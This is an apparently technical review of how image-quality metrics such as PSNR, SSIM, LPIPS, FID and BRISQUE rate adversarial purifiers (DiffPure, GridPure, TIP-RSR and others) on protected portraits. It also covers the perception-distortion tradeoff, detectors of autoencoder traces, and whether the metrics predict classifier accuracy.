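| TIP-RSR | 31.39 | 0.911 | 0.128 | 30.5 | 18.4 |

Sun and colleagues do not name the reference set for FID, but scores near 30 from only 100 images suggest that it was the clean originals. If so, FID here partly measures fidelity. *FDIR* (2026), a paper on restoring compressed photos, also compares 100 restored images with their originals to compute FID. Sun and colleagues give no BRISQUE score for the clean portraits and no error bars, so small differences between scores mean little.

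### Why the diffusion purifiers split the metrics

GridPure had the lowest PSNR of the four purifiers under all eight protections but the best SSIM of the three diffusion purifiers under seven of them. Under Anti-Forgery, its squared error was nearly 1.9 times FreqPure's. One plausible cause is a slight drift in brightness or colour. GridPure runs a diffusion model repeatedly, and Nie and colleagues note that these models are sensitive to image colours.

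A rough calculation shows that a small drift would be enough to explain the PSNR gap. The two PSNR values correspond to mean squared errors of about 154 and 82. If GridPure's other errors were as large as FreqPure's, a uniform shift of 8.5 levels out of 255 would account for the difference of 72. On a mid-grey patch, that shift lowers SSIM's luminance term only to about 0.998 and leaves the contrast and structure terms unchanged.

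FreqPure's high PSNR probably comes from the broad waves it copies, since these account for most of the variation in a natural photo. Its poor FID and BRISQUE may come from the sharp cut-off where it switches from copied waves to generated ones, which can leave faint ripples beside edges, called ringing. *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026) lists ringing and blur among the faults that alter BRISQUE's statistics. Ringing would add little squared error, but it would appear in all 100 portraits, and FID responds strongly to a change that every image shares.

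DiffPure had the best BRISQUE score of the four purifiers under every protection, although Sun and colleagues describe its pictures as overly smooth, and smoothing should make BRISQUE worse. DiffPure may leave enough fine grain to offset the lost detail, as added noise did in the earlier worked example of a blurred patch. Or BRISQUE may be unreliable on diffusion output, as Kukuzei and colleagues found for enlarged images.

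### A perturbation that GridPure left behind

DF-RAP was an exception to the usual pattern, because Sun and colleagues found when they edited the purified portraits that GridPure had failed to remove its perturbation. Comparing GridPure's scores on DF-RAP and Anti-Forgery therefore gives an idea of how each metric responds to leftover perturbation. DiffPure's scores serve as a control.

| Purifier and protection | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FID ↓ | BRISQUE ↓ |
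|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridPure, Anti-Forgery | 26.26 | 0.830 | 0.226 | 63.9 | 32.8 |
| GridPure, DF-RAP | 26.06 | 0.741 | 0.370 | 95.1 | 44.0 |
| DiffPure, Anti-Forgery | 28.22 | 0.788 | 0.243 | 45.1 | 11.9 |
| DiffPure, DF-RAP | 28.01 | 0.773 | 0.251 | 45.6 | 10.1 |

PSNR fell by 0.2 dB for both purifiers, so it did not show that GridPure had failed. LPIPS rose by 64% and FID by 49% for GridPure, while both barely changed for DiffPure.

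The extra squared error in GridPure's output corresponds to noise of less than 3 levels per colour value. This is small compared with its existing error of about 12 levels, but it would lower SSIM from 1 to about 0.89 on a perfectly flat patch. Portraits have a lot of smooth skin and plain background, so leftover perturbation of this size could explain most of the drop in SSIM.

GridPure's LPIPS was worse under Mist and PhotoGuard (about 0.30 for both) than under FaceLock, AdvDM(−) and Silencer-I (about 0.16). DiffPure had the best LPIPS of the diffusion purifiers under Mist and PhotoGuard, so their ranking on this metric depends on the protection.

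### How often two metrics agree

Each protection allows three pairwise comparisons between the diffusion purifiers, for a total of 24. The next table shows how many times each pair of metrics gave the better score to the same purifier. Two unrelated metrics would agree about 12 times.

| | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| SSIM | | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| LPIPS | | | 20 | 17 |
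| FID | | | | 21 |

These counts are a rough guide, because all the comparisons use the same faces and only three purifiers. PSNR and LPIPS gave opposite results in 20 of 24 comparisons, mostly because of FreqPure. PSNR and SSIM agreed less than half the time, so on these portraits a gain in one is a poor predictor of a gain in the other.

LPIPS and FID agree because both use features from networks trained to classify photos and because, with only 100 paired images, FID stays close to the average change in each image's features. BRISQUE uses no such network, so it probably agrees with FID because some artefacts, especially FreqPure's, are strong enough to affect both.

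Other studies rank the same purifiers differently. On portraits and paintings 512 pixels wide, Zhao, Duan and colleagues found that GridPure beat DiffPure on PSNR by more than 7 dB (30.60 against 23.20 for one protection). But DiffPure had the higher PSNR for all nine protections that *Silence is Golden* (Gan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested on CelebA-HQ. DiffPure's 256-pixel limit may explain its lower PSNR in the first study, since shrinking an image for DiffPure and enlarging the result would lose a lot of detail.

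GridPure's settings or image sizes probably differed too, since Sun and colleagues needed nearly seven minutes per image, while the original paper reported about two minutes on an older graphics card. FreqPure's ranking is also unstable. It beat DiffPure on LPIPS when Huang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10.

### TIP-RSR and its two halves

TIP-RSR beat the three diffusion purifiers on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS under all eight protections. It also had the best FID under seven of them, but DiffPure did slightly better under Mist (66.1 against 68.8). DiffPure beat TIP-RSR on BRISQUE under all eight. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the 20% of the protected image that TIP-RSR mixes in.

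BRISQUE does not use the original image, so TIP-RSR's closeness to the original does not improve its score. A lower score also may not mean a more faithful texture. If the clean portraits score about 18, TIP-RSR's 18.4 matches them better than DiffPure's 11.9. Without the clean portraits' score, we can't tell which purifier came closer to it.

The metrics also disagree about the parts of TIP-RSR. Sun and colleagues tested ESRGAN alone and GFPGAN alone on portraits protected by Silencer-I, compressing the images with JPEG and shrinking them before GFPGAN.

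| Method | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN alone | 31.09 | 0.864 | 0.167 | 51.2 |
| GFPGAN alone | 29.18 | 0.825 | 0.127 | 32.5 |
| TIP-RSR | 30.77 | 0.867 | 0.137 | 32.5 |

ESRGAN scored best on PSNR, but GFPGAN scored best on LPIPS, probably because GFPGAN redraws facial detail from what it has learned about faces. The new detail is sharp and typical of a face, which improves its LPIPS and FID scores, but it doesn't match the original pixel by pixel, which lowers its PSNR.

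This split disappeared under FaceLock, where GFPGAN beat ESRGAN on all four metrics, including PSNR (29.31 against 28.55). ESRGAN may have left more of the FaceLock perturbation in place.

### Large image-editing models as purifiers

The same split was stronger with three large image-editing models. Sun and colleagues do not name the protection, but TIP-RSR's scores are identical to those for Silencer-I. The table therefore adds DiffPure's scores for Silencer-I.

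| Purifier | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FID ↓ | BRISQUE ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 23.26 | 0.672 | 0.233 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
| Wan2.7-Image-Pro | 26.13 | 0.782 | 0.184 | 38.9 | 5.5 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 27.58 | 0.839 | 0.134 | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| TIP-RSR | 30.77 | 0.867 | 0.137 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| DiffPure | 27.18 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 55.3 | 11.0 |

Seedream 4.5 had the best FID and, narrowly, the best LPIPS, but its squared error was twice TIP-RSR's. Wan2.7-Image-Pro had by far the best BRISQUE, but its squared error was nearly three times TIP-RSR's.

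An editing model regenerates the whole picture. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, who also used one as a purifier, describe this as projecting the protected image back towards natural images. Skin and hair can then have realistic texture even if every strand of hair has moved slightly. This would explain good FID and BRISQUE scores alongside a low PSNR, though a change in colour or lighting would also lower PSNR.

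Qwen-Image-Edit and DiffPure scored almost the same on LPIPS, FID and BRISQUE, but Qwen-Image-Edit had about 2.5 times the squared error. None of the five metrics measures whether the face still belongs to the same person, which may matter more for a portrait than any of these differences.

### Before and after purification

Sun and colleagues also scored portraits before and after TIP-RSR for four other protections. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of them, SDS(+) and SDS(−), and compared them with the older AdvDM(+), using a budget of 16/255 for all three. That budget guarantees a PSNR of only about 24 dB for an attacked image, so a purifier has more room to improve the image than with the smaller budgets common in attacks on classifiers. Each cell gives the scores before and after purification,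 in that order.

| Protection | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FID ↓ | BRISQUE ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM(+) | 27.36 → 27.97 | 0.588 → 0.784 | 0.403 → 0.257 | 125 → 90 | 17.4 → 8.8 |
| SDS(−) | 28.56 → 31.04 | 0.617 → 0.855 | 0.211 → 0.150 | 56 → 41 | 52.0 → 34.1 |
| SDS(+) | 27.61 → 27.22 | 0.618 → 0.761 | 0.406 → 0.271 | 132 → 106 | 13.7 → 7.8 |
| Silencer-II | 25.91 → 26.62 | 0.610 → 0.717 | 0.436 → 0.335 | 183 → 123 | 12.0 → 25.3 |

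Under SDS(+), PSNR got slightly worse while the other four metrics improved. TIP-RSR probably removed fine grain from smooth areas, where SSIM penalises grain heavily, and introduced slightly larger errors around hair and facial features, where SSIM penalises errors less. PSNR weights both kinds of error equally.

Silencer-II produced the opposite exception, with better BRISQUE scores for the protected portraits than for the purified ones, although every other metric improved after purification. Most protections add noise directly to the pixels, but Gan and colleagues' Silencer-II adjusts a diffusion model's internal representation of the portrait and generates the protected image from it. The changes are large, but they may have the pixel statistics of an ordinary generated picture, which would give a good BRISQUE score. After purification with TIP-RSR, the portraits scored 25.3, close to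 the 24.2 for Silencer-I, so the worse score may reflect traces left by TIP-RSR itself.

That can't be the whole explanation, because AdvDM(+) and SDS(+) do add noise to the pixels, and their portraits also scored well on BRISQUE. Noise itself may improve the score. *Discovering Limitations of Image Quality Assessments with Noised Deep Learning Image Sets* (2022) reports that BRISQUE sometimes improved as noise increased in small images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

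Before purification, SDS(−) had by far the worst BRISQUE score, at 52.0, but better LPIPS and FID scores than AdvDM(+). People also preferred SDS(−) when Xue and colleagues asked them to rate protected images, giving it 4.55 and AdvDM(+) 2.94, where higher is better. The SDS(−) perturbation follows the edges in the picture, which makes it less noticeable. The ratings and the metric scores come from separate studies that used different images.

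### Typical faults and the expected scores

A purifier can combine several faults in one picture, and work on image restoration helps to separate them. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) reports that restoration methods designed for high PSNR got the best PSNR and SSIM scores, although their pictures were severely over-smoothed. The smoothed pictures scored worse on LPIPS, but LPIPS also ranked older generative networks above diffusion models whose pictures looked better.

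Invented detail is harder to judge because it may be right or wrong. In examples from *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025), the reconstruction that looked more faithful scored slightly worse on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than the other reconstruction. Small differences in these metrics therefore can't show which purifier restored a face correctly.

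*A unified Benchmark for Multi-Frame Image Restoration under Severe Refractive Warping* (2026) warns that PSNR and SSIM also misjudge slightly misaligned images. Suppose that a purifier shifts a texture sideways by one pixel. If the texture has variance V and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of r, then

MSE = 2V(1 − r) and SSIM ≈ r

If an image has pixel variance V = 400 and its correlation with a slightly shifted copy is r = 0.8, the copy scores a PSNR of 26.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.80. Wan2.7-Image-Pro's scores are close to these, so a small shift alone could produce them, though this doesn't prove that the model shifts its pictures. The shift leaves BRISQUE's histograms almost unchanged.

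The last table gives the response to expect when each fault occurs alone. The entries are inferences from the formulas and the results above.

| Fault | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Slightly worse | Worse in texture, little change in flat areas | Worse | Worse, because all images lose detail | Usually worse, but leftover grain can hide it |
| Leftover perturbation | Almost no change if the purifier's own errors are larger | Worse, mainly in flat areas | Often much worse | Often worse | Better or worse, depending on the pattern |
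| Invented detail | Worse | Worse | Slightly worse if the detail resembles the original | Little change if the detail is typical of the set | Little change, or better |
| Misalignment | Much worse in fine texture | Much worse in fine texture | Usually less affected | Little change | Little change |

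## Why can a purifier score well on fidelity and still produce unnatural images?

The image a purifier receives could usually have come from several different clean originals. The output with the smallest expected error is then a compromise between them, and a compromise between natural images often looks unnatural. If a strand of hair could lie in any of three places, for example, this output is a faint smear across all three. No fidelity metric removes this conflict between fidelity and naturalness in general, but its size depends heavily on how much noise the purifier adds.

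### A two-value example

Suppose an image is a single number, and natural images are +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The purifier receives y, the original plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of example to show how two purifiers can treat the same noisy input differently.

The posterior mean is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability, and it gives the smallest possible squared error. Here +1 is e^(2y) times as likely as −1, so the average works out as

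posterior mean = (e^y − e^(−y)) / (e^y + e^(−y)) = tanh(y)

If y is 0.2, the output is about 0.2. The output always lies strictly between −1 and +1, so the purifier with the lowest error never returns a natural value.

Two other rules always return +1 or −1. The sign rule returns +1 if y is positive and −1 if it is negative. Posterior sampling draws one of the possible originals at random, weighted by their probabilities given y. For y = 0.2, it returns +1 with probability 0.60 and −1 with probability 0.40.

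| Rule | Output for y = 0.2 | Average squared error | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.20 | 0.45 | Never natural |
| Sign rule | +1 | 0.63 | Half +1, half −1, like the originals |
| Posterior sample | +1 or −1, at random | 0.90 | Half +1, half −1, like the originals |

The sign rule is wrong when the noise pushes a value across zero, which happens 15.9% of the time. Each mistake has a squared error of 2² = 4, so the mean squared error is 0.159 × 4 ≈ 0.63. The posterior sample has exactly twice the mean squared error of the posterior mean, because the sample and the true original are independent draws from the same distribution. Compared with the posterior mean, PSNR is 1.5 dB lower for the sign rule and 3 dB lower for the posterior sample.

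The posterior mean also has too little variance. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) explains this with the law of total variance. The variance of the originals equals the variance of the posterior mean plus the average variance that remains after seeing y. In the example, the originals have variance 1, the posterior mean has 0.55, and the remaining 0.45 is lost. In a photograph, the missing variance appears as low contrast and smooth texture.

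Adding grain doesn't solve the problem. Independent noise with a variance of 0.45 would bring the total variance back to 1, but it would raise the error to 0.90, and the outputs still wouldn't be +1 or −1. A metric based only on variance wouldn't detect this.

### Blau and Michaeli's theorem

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that the conflict between fidelity and naturalness also arises with measures other than squared error. It measures fidelity by distortion, which is the average difference between an output and its own original, by any measure. It measures naturalness by perceptual quality, which is the distance between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of natural images, so 0 is perfect.

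For each level of distortion D, their function P(D) gives the smallest distance from natural images that any method can reach:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to average distortion ≤ D

Here p_X is the distribution of natural images, p_X̂ is the distribution of outputs, and d is the distance between them. The theorem shows that P(D) never increases as D grows and that it is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then levels off. Convexity requires a mild condition on d, which most common distances satisfy. Neither property requires any condition on the distortion measure, so the theorem covers SSIM (inverted so that lower is better) and distances between neural-network features, such as LPIPS.

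Allowing more distortion only adds to the permitted purifiers, so the smallest achievable distance from natural images can't increase. The curve is also convex, because we can mix any two purifiers by tossing a coin for each image to decide which to use. The mixture's distortion is the average of the two, and its distance from natural images is at most the average of theirs, so the curve can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points.

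The perception-distortion curve is steepest where distortion is lowest, so the last small gain in fidelity can make images look much less natural. A purifier that is already close to the minimum error might gain a fraction of a decibel in PSNR by smoothing out the little texture it had kept.

The non-increasing curve can be flat in special cases. In the two-value example, if distortion counts only whether an output is exactly right, the sign rule has the lowest distortion and is also perfectly natural. Now suppose the originals can also be 0, with probabilities of 40% for +1, 40% for −1 and 20% for 0. Choosing the most probable original then never gives 0, so the outputs are no longer perfectly natural. Blau and Michaeli prove that when a single method minimises the distortion, an arbitrarily small change to the data can stop the lowest-distortion outputs from being perfectly natural.

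They show the same effect with pictures made of 100 tiles, most containing a handwritten digit and about one in eleven blank. After they added noise, the posterior mean was blurry, while the most probable originals were sharp but had more blank tiles as the noise rose. Some blank tiles are natural in this dataset, but too many are unnatural, and a metric such as BRISQUE, which scores one picture at a time, cannot detect the excess.

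### The cost in squared error

Blau and Michaeli also proved that naturalness has a limited price when distortion is squared error. A posterior sample matches the natural distribution perfectly and has twice the minimum error, so the price never has to exceed 3 dB of PSNR. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, then found the exact curve:

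D(P) = D* + max(P* − P, 0)²

P is now the largest permitted distance from the natural distribution, and D(P) is the smallest squared error within that limit. D* is the squared error of the posterior mean, and P* is the distance between the posterior mean's outputs and natural images. Both distances are Wasserstein-2 distances, defined as the square root of the smallest average squared gap between matched outputs and natural images. FID comes from the same matching problem.

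The formula gives the right answer for the two-value example. The best matching pairs every positive output with +1 and every negative one with −1. The average squared gap, (1 − |tanh(y)|)², is about 0.185, so P* is 0.43. Perfect naturalness means P = 0, and

D(0) = 0.45 + 0.185 = 0.635

This is the error of the sign rule, so no perfectly natural purifier can have a lower error. The posterior sample's extra error of about 0.26 does not make its output more natural. Freirich and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling often adds unnecessary error. It is optimal, for example, when some parts of the signal survive perfectly and nothing is known about the rest, but they consider this case unlikely in practice.

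They also show that averaging the outputs of the best natural method and the posterior mean can reach any point on the curve. An equal mix of tanh(y) and the sign rule halves the distance to 0.215 and raises the error only from 0.45 to about 0.50, or 0.4 dB. Removing the remaining distance raises the error by another 1.1 dB. A purifier developer could therefore gain a lot of naturalness, at least as measured by this distance, by giving up a little PSNR.

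### Where real methods fall

The theorems describe the best possible methods, and real ones can be far from the limit, so a poorly trained purifier can improve on fidelity and naturalness together. Blau and Michaeli scored 16 methods for enlarging photos, measuring naturalness with NIQE and fidelity with six metrics, including SSIM and a distance between network features. No method was among the best on both. Close to the limit, better fidelity went with worse naturalness, but further away the two could improve together. The methods with the best NIQE had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, close to the theorem's 3 dB.

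One recommendation is to report a full-reference metric and a no-reference metric side by side, and to say that one method beats another only if it wins on both. By that rule, TIP-RSR beats DiffPure on the Anti-Forgery portraits with PSNR and FID, but neither method wins with PSNR and BRISQUE, so the result depends on the choice of naturalness metric. Later evidence also weakens the advice in one respect, because the rankings of NIQE, a no-reference metric, were unrelated to human ratings on images enlarged by diffusion models.

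Zilberstein and colleagues showed the tradeoff in a single network, a denoiser with a control that shifts its output from the posterior mean towards a sharp, natural image. On portraits with added noise, FID improved steadily as the squared error rose. When they used the denoiser to restore animal photos with 90% of the pixels missing, moving the control from one end to the other lowered PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB but improved FID from 13.49 to 9.11 and LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.122.

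LPIPS was better for the more natural images here, even though it is a fidelity metric. This doesn't contradict Blau and Michaeli, because the posterior mean minimises squared error and its LPIPS can still be much improved. They also found that the tradeoff tends to be milder for metrics that capture what an image shows. A good LPIPS is therefore better evidence against smoothing than a good PSNR, but the theorem still applies to a purifier that minimises LPIPS.

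### The purifier's own noise

The tradeoff is small when there is little uncertainty about the original image. If the noise in the two-value example has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the sign rule's error falls from 0.63 to 0.09. Zilberstein and colleagues saw the same pattern on portraits, where the gap between the two ends of the range was narrow at their lowest noise level and wide at the highest.

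A small adversarial perturbation leaves most of the original image visible. DiffPure then adds noise several times larger than the perturbation, and that noise causes most of the uncertainty about fine detail.

The diffusion model learned to predict noise with a squared-error loss, so a single denoising step gives roughly the posterior mean, as Li and colleagues point out. DiffPure takes many small steps with fresh random noise and ends up closer to a posterior sample, which helps explain its low PSNR. When Yuezhang and Wei purified CIFAR-10 images, DDIM, which makes no random draws while denoising, scored 2.3 dB higher than DDPM. Sampling can lower PSNR by up to 3 dB, so it could account for that gap, although nobody checked that the two sets of images were equally natural.

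Sampling can't explain larger gaps. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) trained a purifier called MAEP to return images close to their clean originals. MAEP uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image.

| Purifier (ImageNet) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| MAEP | 34.80 | 0.93 |
| DDA | 25.51 | 0.75 |
| DiffPure | 25.50 | 0.73 |
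| MimicDiffusion | 22.06 | 0.68 |
| ScoreOpt-O | 22.01 | 0.52 |

DiffPure's squared error is about 8.5 times MAEP's, which makes its PSNR 9.3 dB lower. If producing natural images never has to lower PSNR by more than 3 dB, some purifier working from the same images could match natural photographs and still score roughly 31.8 dB. Most of DiffPure's deficit must then come from something other than naturalness, probably the detail that its noise destroys.

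MAEP's high scores don't show that its pictures are natural. Chen and Lu describe "slight smoothing" in them, as one would expect from training for closeness, and they compare image quality only on PSNR and SSIM. They also point out that diffusion purifiers pull every image towards the photographs in their training set, so a picture with unusual colours can come out looking more typical than the original. Such an output might score well on FID against ordinary photos even though its colours are wrong for that picture.

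### Training for closeness can worsen FID

Li and colleagues changed only the training target in their experiment. Their purifier is a consistency model, which turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single step but is trained to produce a natural image instead of the posterior mean. In the two-value example, it would follow the sign rule.

The researchers added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, purified them and measured FID against the clean images. They did this before and after fine-tuning the model to bring its outputs closer to the originals, using either L1 loss, the average absolute difference between pixel values, or L2 loss, which is based on squared differences. One row of the paper's FID results lists no loss, but the accuracy results have the same layout and define that row as the model without fine-tuning.

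| Fine-tuning loss | FID at noise 0.25 | FID at noise 0.5 | FID at noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 155.3 | 350.3 |
| L1 | 96.8 | 205.7 | 383.6 |
| L2 | 102.1 | 214.8 | 375.4 |
| LPIPS | 20.5 | 100.9 | 338.1 |

At the lowest noise level, training to match pixel values made FID 60 to 70% worse, while training on LPIPS cut it by two thirds. At the highest noise level, every version scored very badly, so the choice of loss mattered much less.

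The L2 result matches the theory, since L2 loss pulls the model towards the posterior mean. L1 loss favours the median of each pixel instead, which can be worse. If a dark hair is equally likely to be in any of three places, the pixels in each place are dark only a third of the time, so their median is the background colour and the hair disappears.

LPIPS's advantage is harder to interpret. LPIPS and FID rely on similar features, so training on one helps a model score well on the other. FID also used the clean originals as its reference set, so it partly measured fidelity. KID or FID with DINOv2 features, computed against separate photos, would test naturalness more fairly. Comparing L1, L2 and no fine-tuning avoids the problem of similar features, and it gives stronger evidence that closeness in pixels can make a set of images less natural.

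Another of their results shows how far real purifiers can be from the theoretical limit. The consistency model's outputs were closer to the originals, on average, than those of a one-step DDPM, which approximates the posterior mean. A perfect posterior mean would have had a lower squared error than the consistency model. The two networks came from different training runs, and differences in their quality may have outweighed the tradeoff.

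### Does blending explain TIP-RSR's BRISQUE?

Sun and colleagues attribute TIP-RSR's weak BRISQUE scores to the protected image it blends into the face, which they say causes "a mild distribution shift from natural images". TIP-RSR had better fidelity than DiffPure, but their results don't establish that it gained this fidelity by making the images less natural.

They also tested five image-enlarging networks on their own, without blending, on portraits protected by Silencer-I. The table also includes DiffPure and the full TIP-RSR against the same protection.

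| Method | Blends in the protected image? | BRISQUE ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | No | 11.03 |
| AdcSR | No | 14.87 |
| TVT | No | 19.58 |
| ESRGAN | No | 21.15 |
| TIP-RSR | Yes, 20% in the face | 24.24 |
| GFPGAN | No | 27.49 |
| WFEN | No | 45.98 |

TIP-RSR's score lies between those of its two parts, GFPGAN and ESRGAN. Each network alone scores far worse than DiffPure, so the gap between TIP-RSR and DiffPure would probably exist even without blending. However, GFPGAN's PSNR and FID in this test differ from those in Sun and colleagues' test of TIP-RSR's parts, so the two tests may have used differently prepared images.

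Sun and colleagues made the right comparison, TIP-RSR with and without the blend, but did not report BRISQUE for it. Blending improved the other four metrics. Under Silencer-I, PSNR rose from 30.29 to 30.77 dB and FID fell from 35.6 to 32.5, and under FaceLock FID fell from 46.3 to 42.9. By FID, at least, the blend moved the portraits closer to the reference set. If that set was the clean originals, part of the FID improvement is better fidelity.

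Some evidence points to leftover perturbation. Of the four protections that Sun and colleagues scored before and after purification, SDS(−) had the worst BRISQUE both times, so whatever raised its score seems to have partly survived. It could have survived through the blend or through ESRGAN, which works directly on the protected image. Silencer-II doesn't fit this pattern, since its score got worse after purification. Measuring BRISQUE on protected and unprotected portraits, with the blend set to 0%, 10% and 20%, would show whether leftover perturbation raises the score.

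### Detectors as a test of distribution shift

A more direct way to test for a shift is to train a detector to tell purified images from photographs. Blau and Michaeli give the exact link between the two. If half the images are real, the best possible detector is right with probability

p = ½ + ½ · d_TV

where d_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any actual detector does no better than the best one, so its results give a minimum for the distance. A detector that is right 90% of the time on new images proves that d_TV is at least 0.8. A detector that fails proves nothing, because a better one might succeed.

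The best evidence so far comes from autoencoders, which compress an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuild it. Stable Diffusion and many similar generators use one, so a purifier built on such a generator passes every picture through it. The copy can look identical to the original. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) gives an extreme example, a picture of geometric shapes in pure black and white. After a pass through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder, the picture had 2,975 colours, and only 52% of its pixels were still exactly black or white. With Stable Diffusion 2, only 15% were. As with tanh(y), most of the new values are close to natural values but are not natural themselves.

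Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, tested whether a detector can find such traces in photographs. The training set had three versions of each of 5,000 photos:

1. the original, labelled real
2. its autoencoder copy, labelled fake
3. a blurred version, labelled real, with just enough blur to give it the same PSNR as the copy

The blurred versions stop the detector from classifying every soft photo as fake. All three versions went through the same JPEG compression, so the detector couldn't use compression to identify the fakes. The detector uses features from the middle layers of DINOv3, a large vision network.

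Pandey then made copies of 1,000 new photos and compared several detectors, each set to flag about 5% of real photos.

| Detector | Fakes used in training | Copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Generated images | 15.2% |
| SimLBR | Generated images | 24.9% |
| Reconstruction probe | Autoencoder copies | 32.0% |
| Déjà VAE, final layer | Autoencoder copies | 50.1% |
| Déjà VAE, middle layers | Autoencoder copies | 97.6% |

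The last detector flagged 97.6% of the copies and only 4 to 5% of the originals, so d_TV is at least about 0.93. Blur doesn't explain the result, because the detector wrongly flagged only 5.0% of mildly blurred photos in a separate test. That rate was 29.8% when Pandey left the blurred versions out of its training. Two sets of images can therefore have the same PSNR while only one shows clear traces of processing.

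The other rows show how much the result depends on the detector. Someone using only the supervised probe might have concluded that the copies were almost indistinguishable from photographs.

Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, had more success with a detector trained on real and fully generated faces but no copies. They tested it on about 1,000 real faces and their copies from four versions of Stable Diffusion, and it labelled the large majority of the copies synthetic. The detector examines 800 small patches at full resolution, which probably preserves faint pixel patterns better than shrinking the whole picture does. When they averaged the frequencies in the images' noise, the averages for the copies were much like those for real photos except for sharp peaks, which they attribute to resizing steps inside the autoencoder.

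These traces are also fragile. In Pandey's tests on generated images, one resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered the detection rate by 19 to 27 percentage points. If a purifier ends with such a step, a detector could classify more of its images as natural even though the step recovers no detail. A fair test would have to apply the same resizing and compression to the photographs.

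A shift can be detectable even when it is small. In the two-value example, an output of 0.999 is as easy to identify as an output of 0.2, because neither is exactly +1 or −1. Total variation is at its maximum for both, while the Wasserstein distance is close to zero for the first. A detector can therefore show that purified images differ from photographs, but another measure is needed to show how much they differ, and whether the difference matters depends on the model or person using the images.

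Neither Pandey nor Mandelli and colleagues tested DiffPure or TIP-RSR, but Pandey's design would be easy to apply to both. A researcher could purify unattacked photos, blur copies of the originals to match the purified images' PSNR, add those copies to the real class, and train a detector on part of the set. If the photos had been attacked, the detector might find the leftover perturbation instead of the purifier's own traces.

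## Do the metrics predict whether a model will read a purified image correctly?

None of the five metrics reliably predicts whether a classifier will label a purified image correctly. A purified image can still contain the perturbation when it is close to the original, and can keep all the information needed for a correct label even when heavily altered. In the one study that compared several predictors across the same purifiers, the best predictor measured how much the purifier shrinks small changes to its input, rather than image quality.

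### High scores, wrong labels

The attacked image itself shows that the metrics can fail to predict whether a model will read an image correctly. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* introduces OSCP (One Step Control Purification), which denoises an image in one step, guided by an outline of its edges. The paper scores 1,000 ImageNet photos after an attack of 8/255 and after two purifiers.

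| Image | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 34.21 | 0.891 | 0.155 |
| After OSCP | 24.13 | 0.734 | 0.237 |
| After DiffPure | 24.11 | 0.716 | 0.262 |

The attacked photos score better on all three metrics. But without a purifier, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled at most 0.01% of attacked photos correctly, even at half that budget.

The same thing can happen between two purifiers. Chen and Lu measured fidelity and accuracy on ImageNet for their own purifier, MAEP, and for several diffusion methods. One of these, DDA, restores photos with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. The accuracies are for ResNet-50, with an attack budget of 4/255.

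| Purifier | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.85% | 0% |
| MAEP | 34.80 | 0.93 | 77.97% | 73.94% |
| DDA | 25.51 | 0.75 | 77.92% | 1.37% |
| DiffPure | 25.50 | 0.73 | 70.01% | 67.11% |

DDA and DiffPure have nearly the same PSNR, but their robust accuracies differ by 66 points. Chen and Lu took DiffPure's accuracies from another paper, so small differences mean little, but a different test set could not explain a gap this large. DDA steers its output towards a smoothed version of the image it receives, which may preserve enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

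Standard accuracy can't separate good purifiers from useless ones either. Chen and Lu trained purifiers on CIFAR-10 with different loss functions, and three of them had standard accuracies between 94.64% and 94.75%. Their robust accuracies were 0.85%, 38.16% and 82.73%. They trained the worst one to reproduce clean images and to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. A network can nearly do both by returning every image unchanged, because the attacked version's pixel values are already close to those of the clean one.

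### The classification-distortion-perception theorem

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added a classifier's error rate to Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff between fidelity and naturalness. They consider images from two classes and a fixed classifier c₀, which does not adapt to the restored images. For each limit D on average distortion and each limit P on the distance from natural images, C(D, P) is the lowest error rate that any restoration method can reach:

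C(D, P) = min error(X̂ | c₀), subject to average distortion ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

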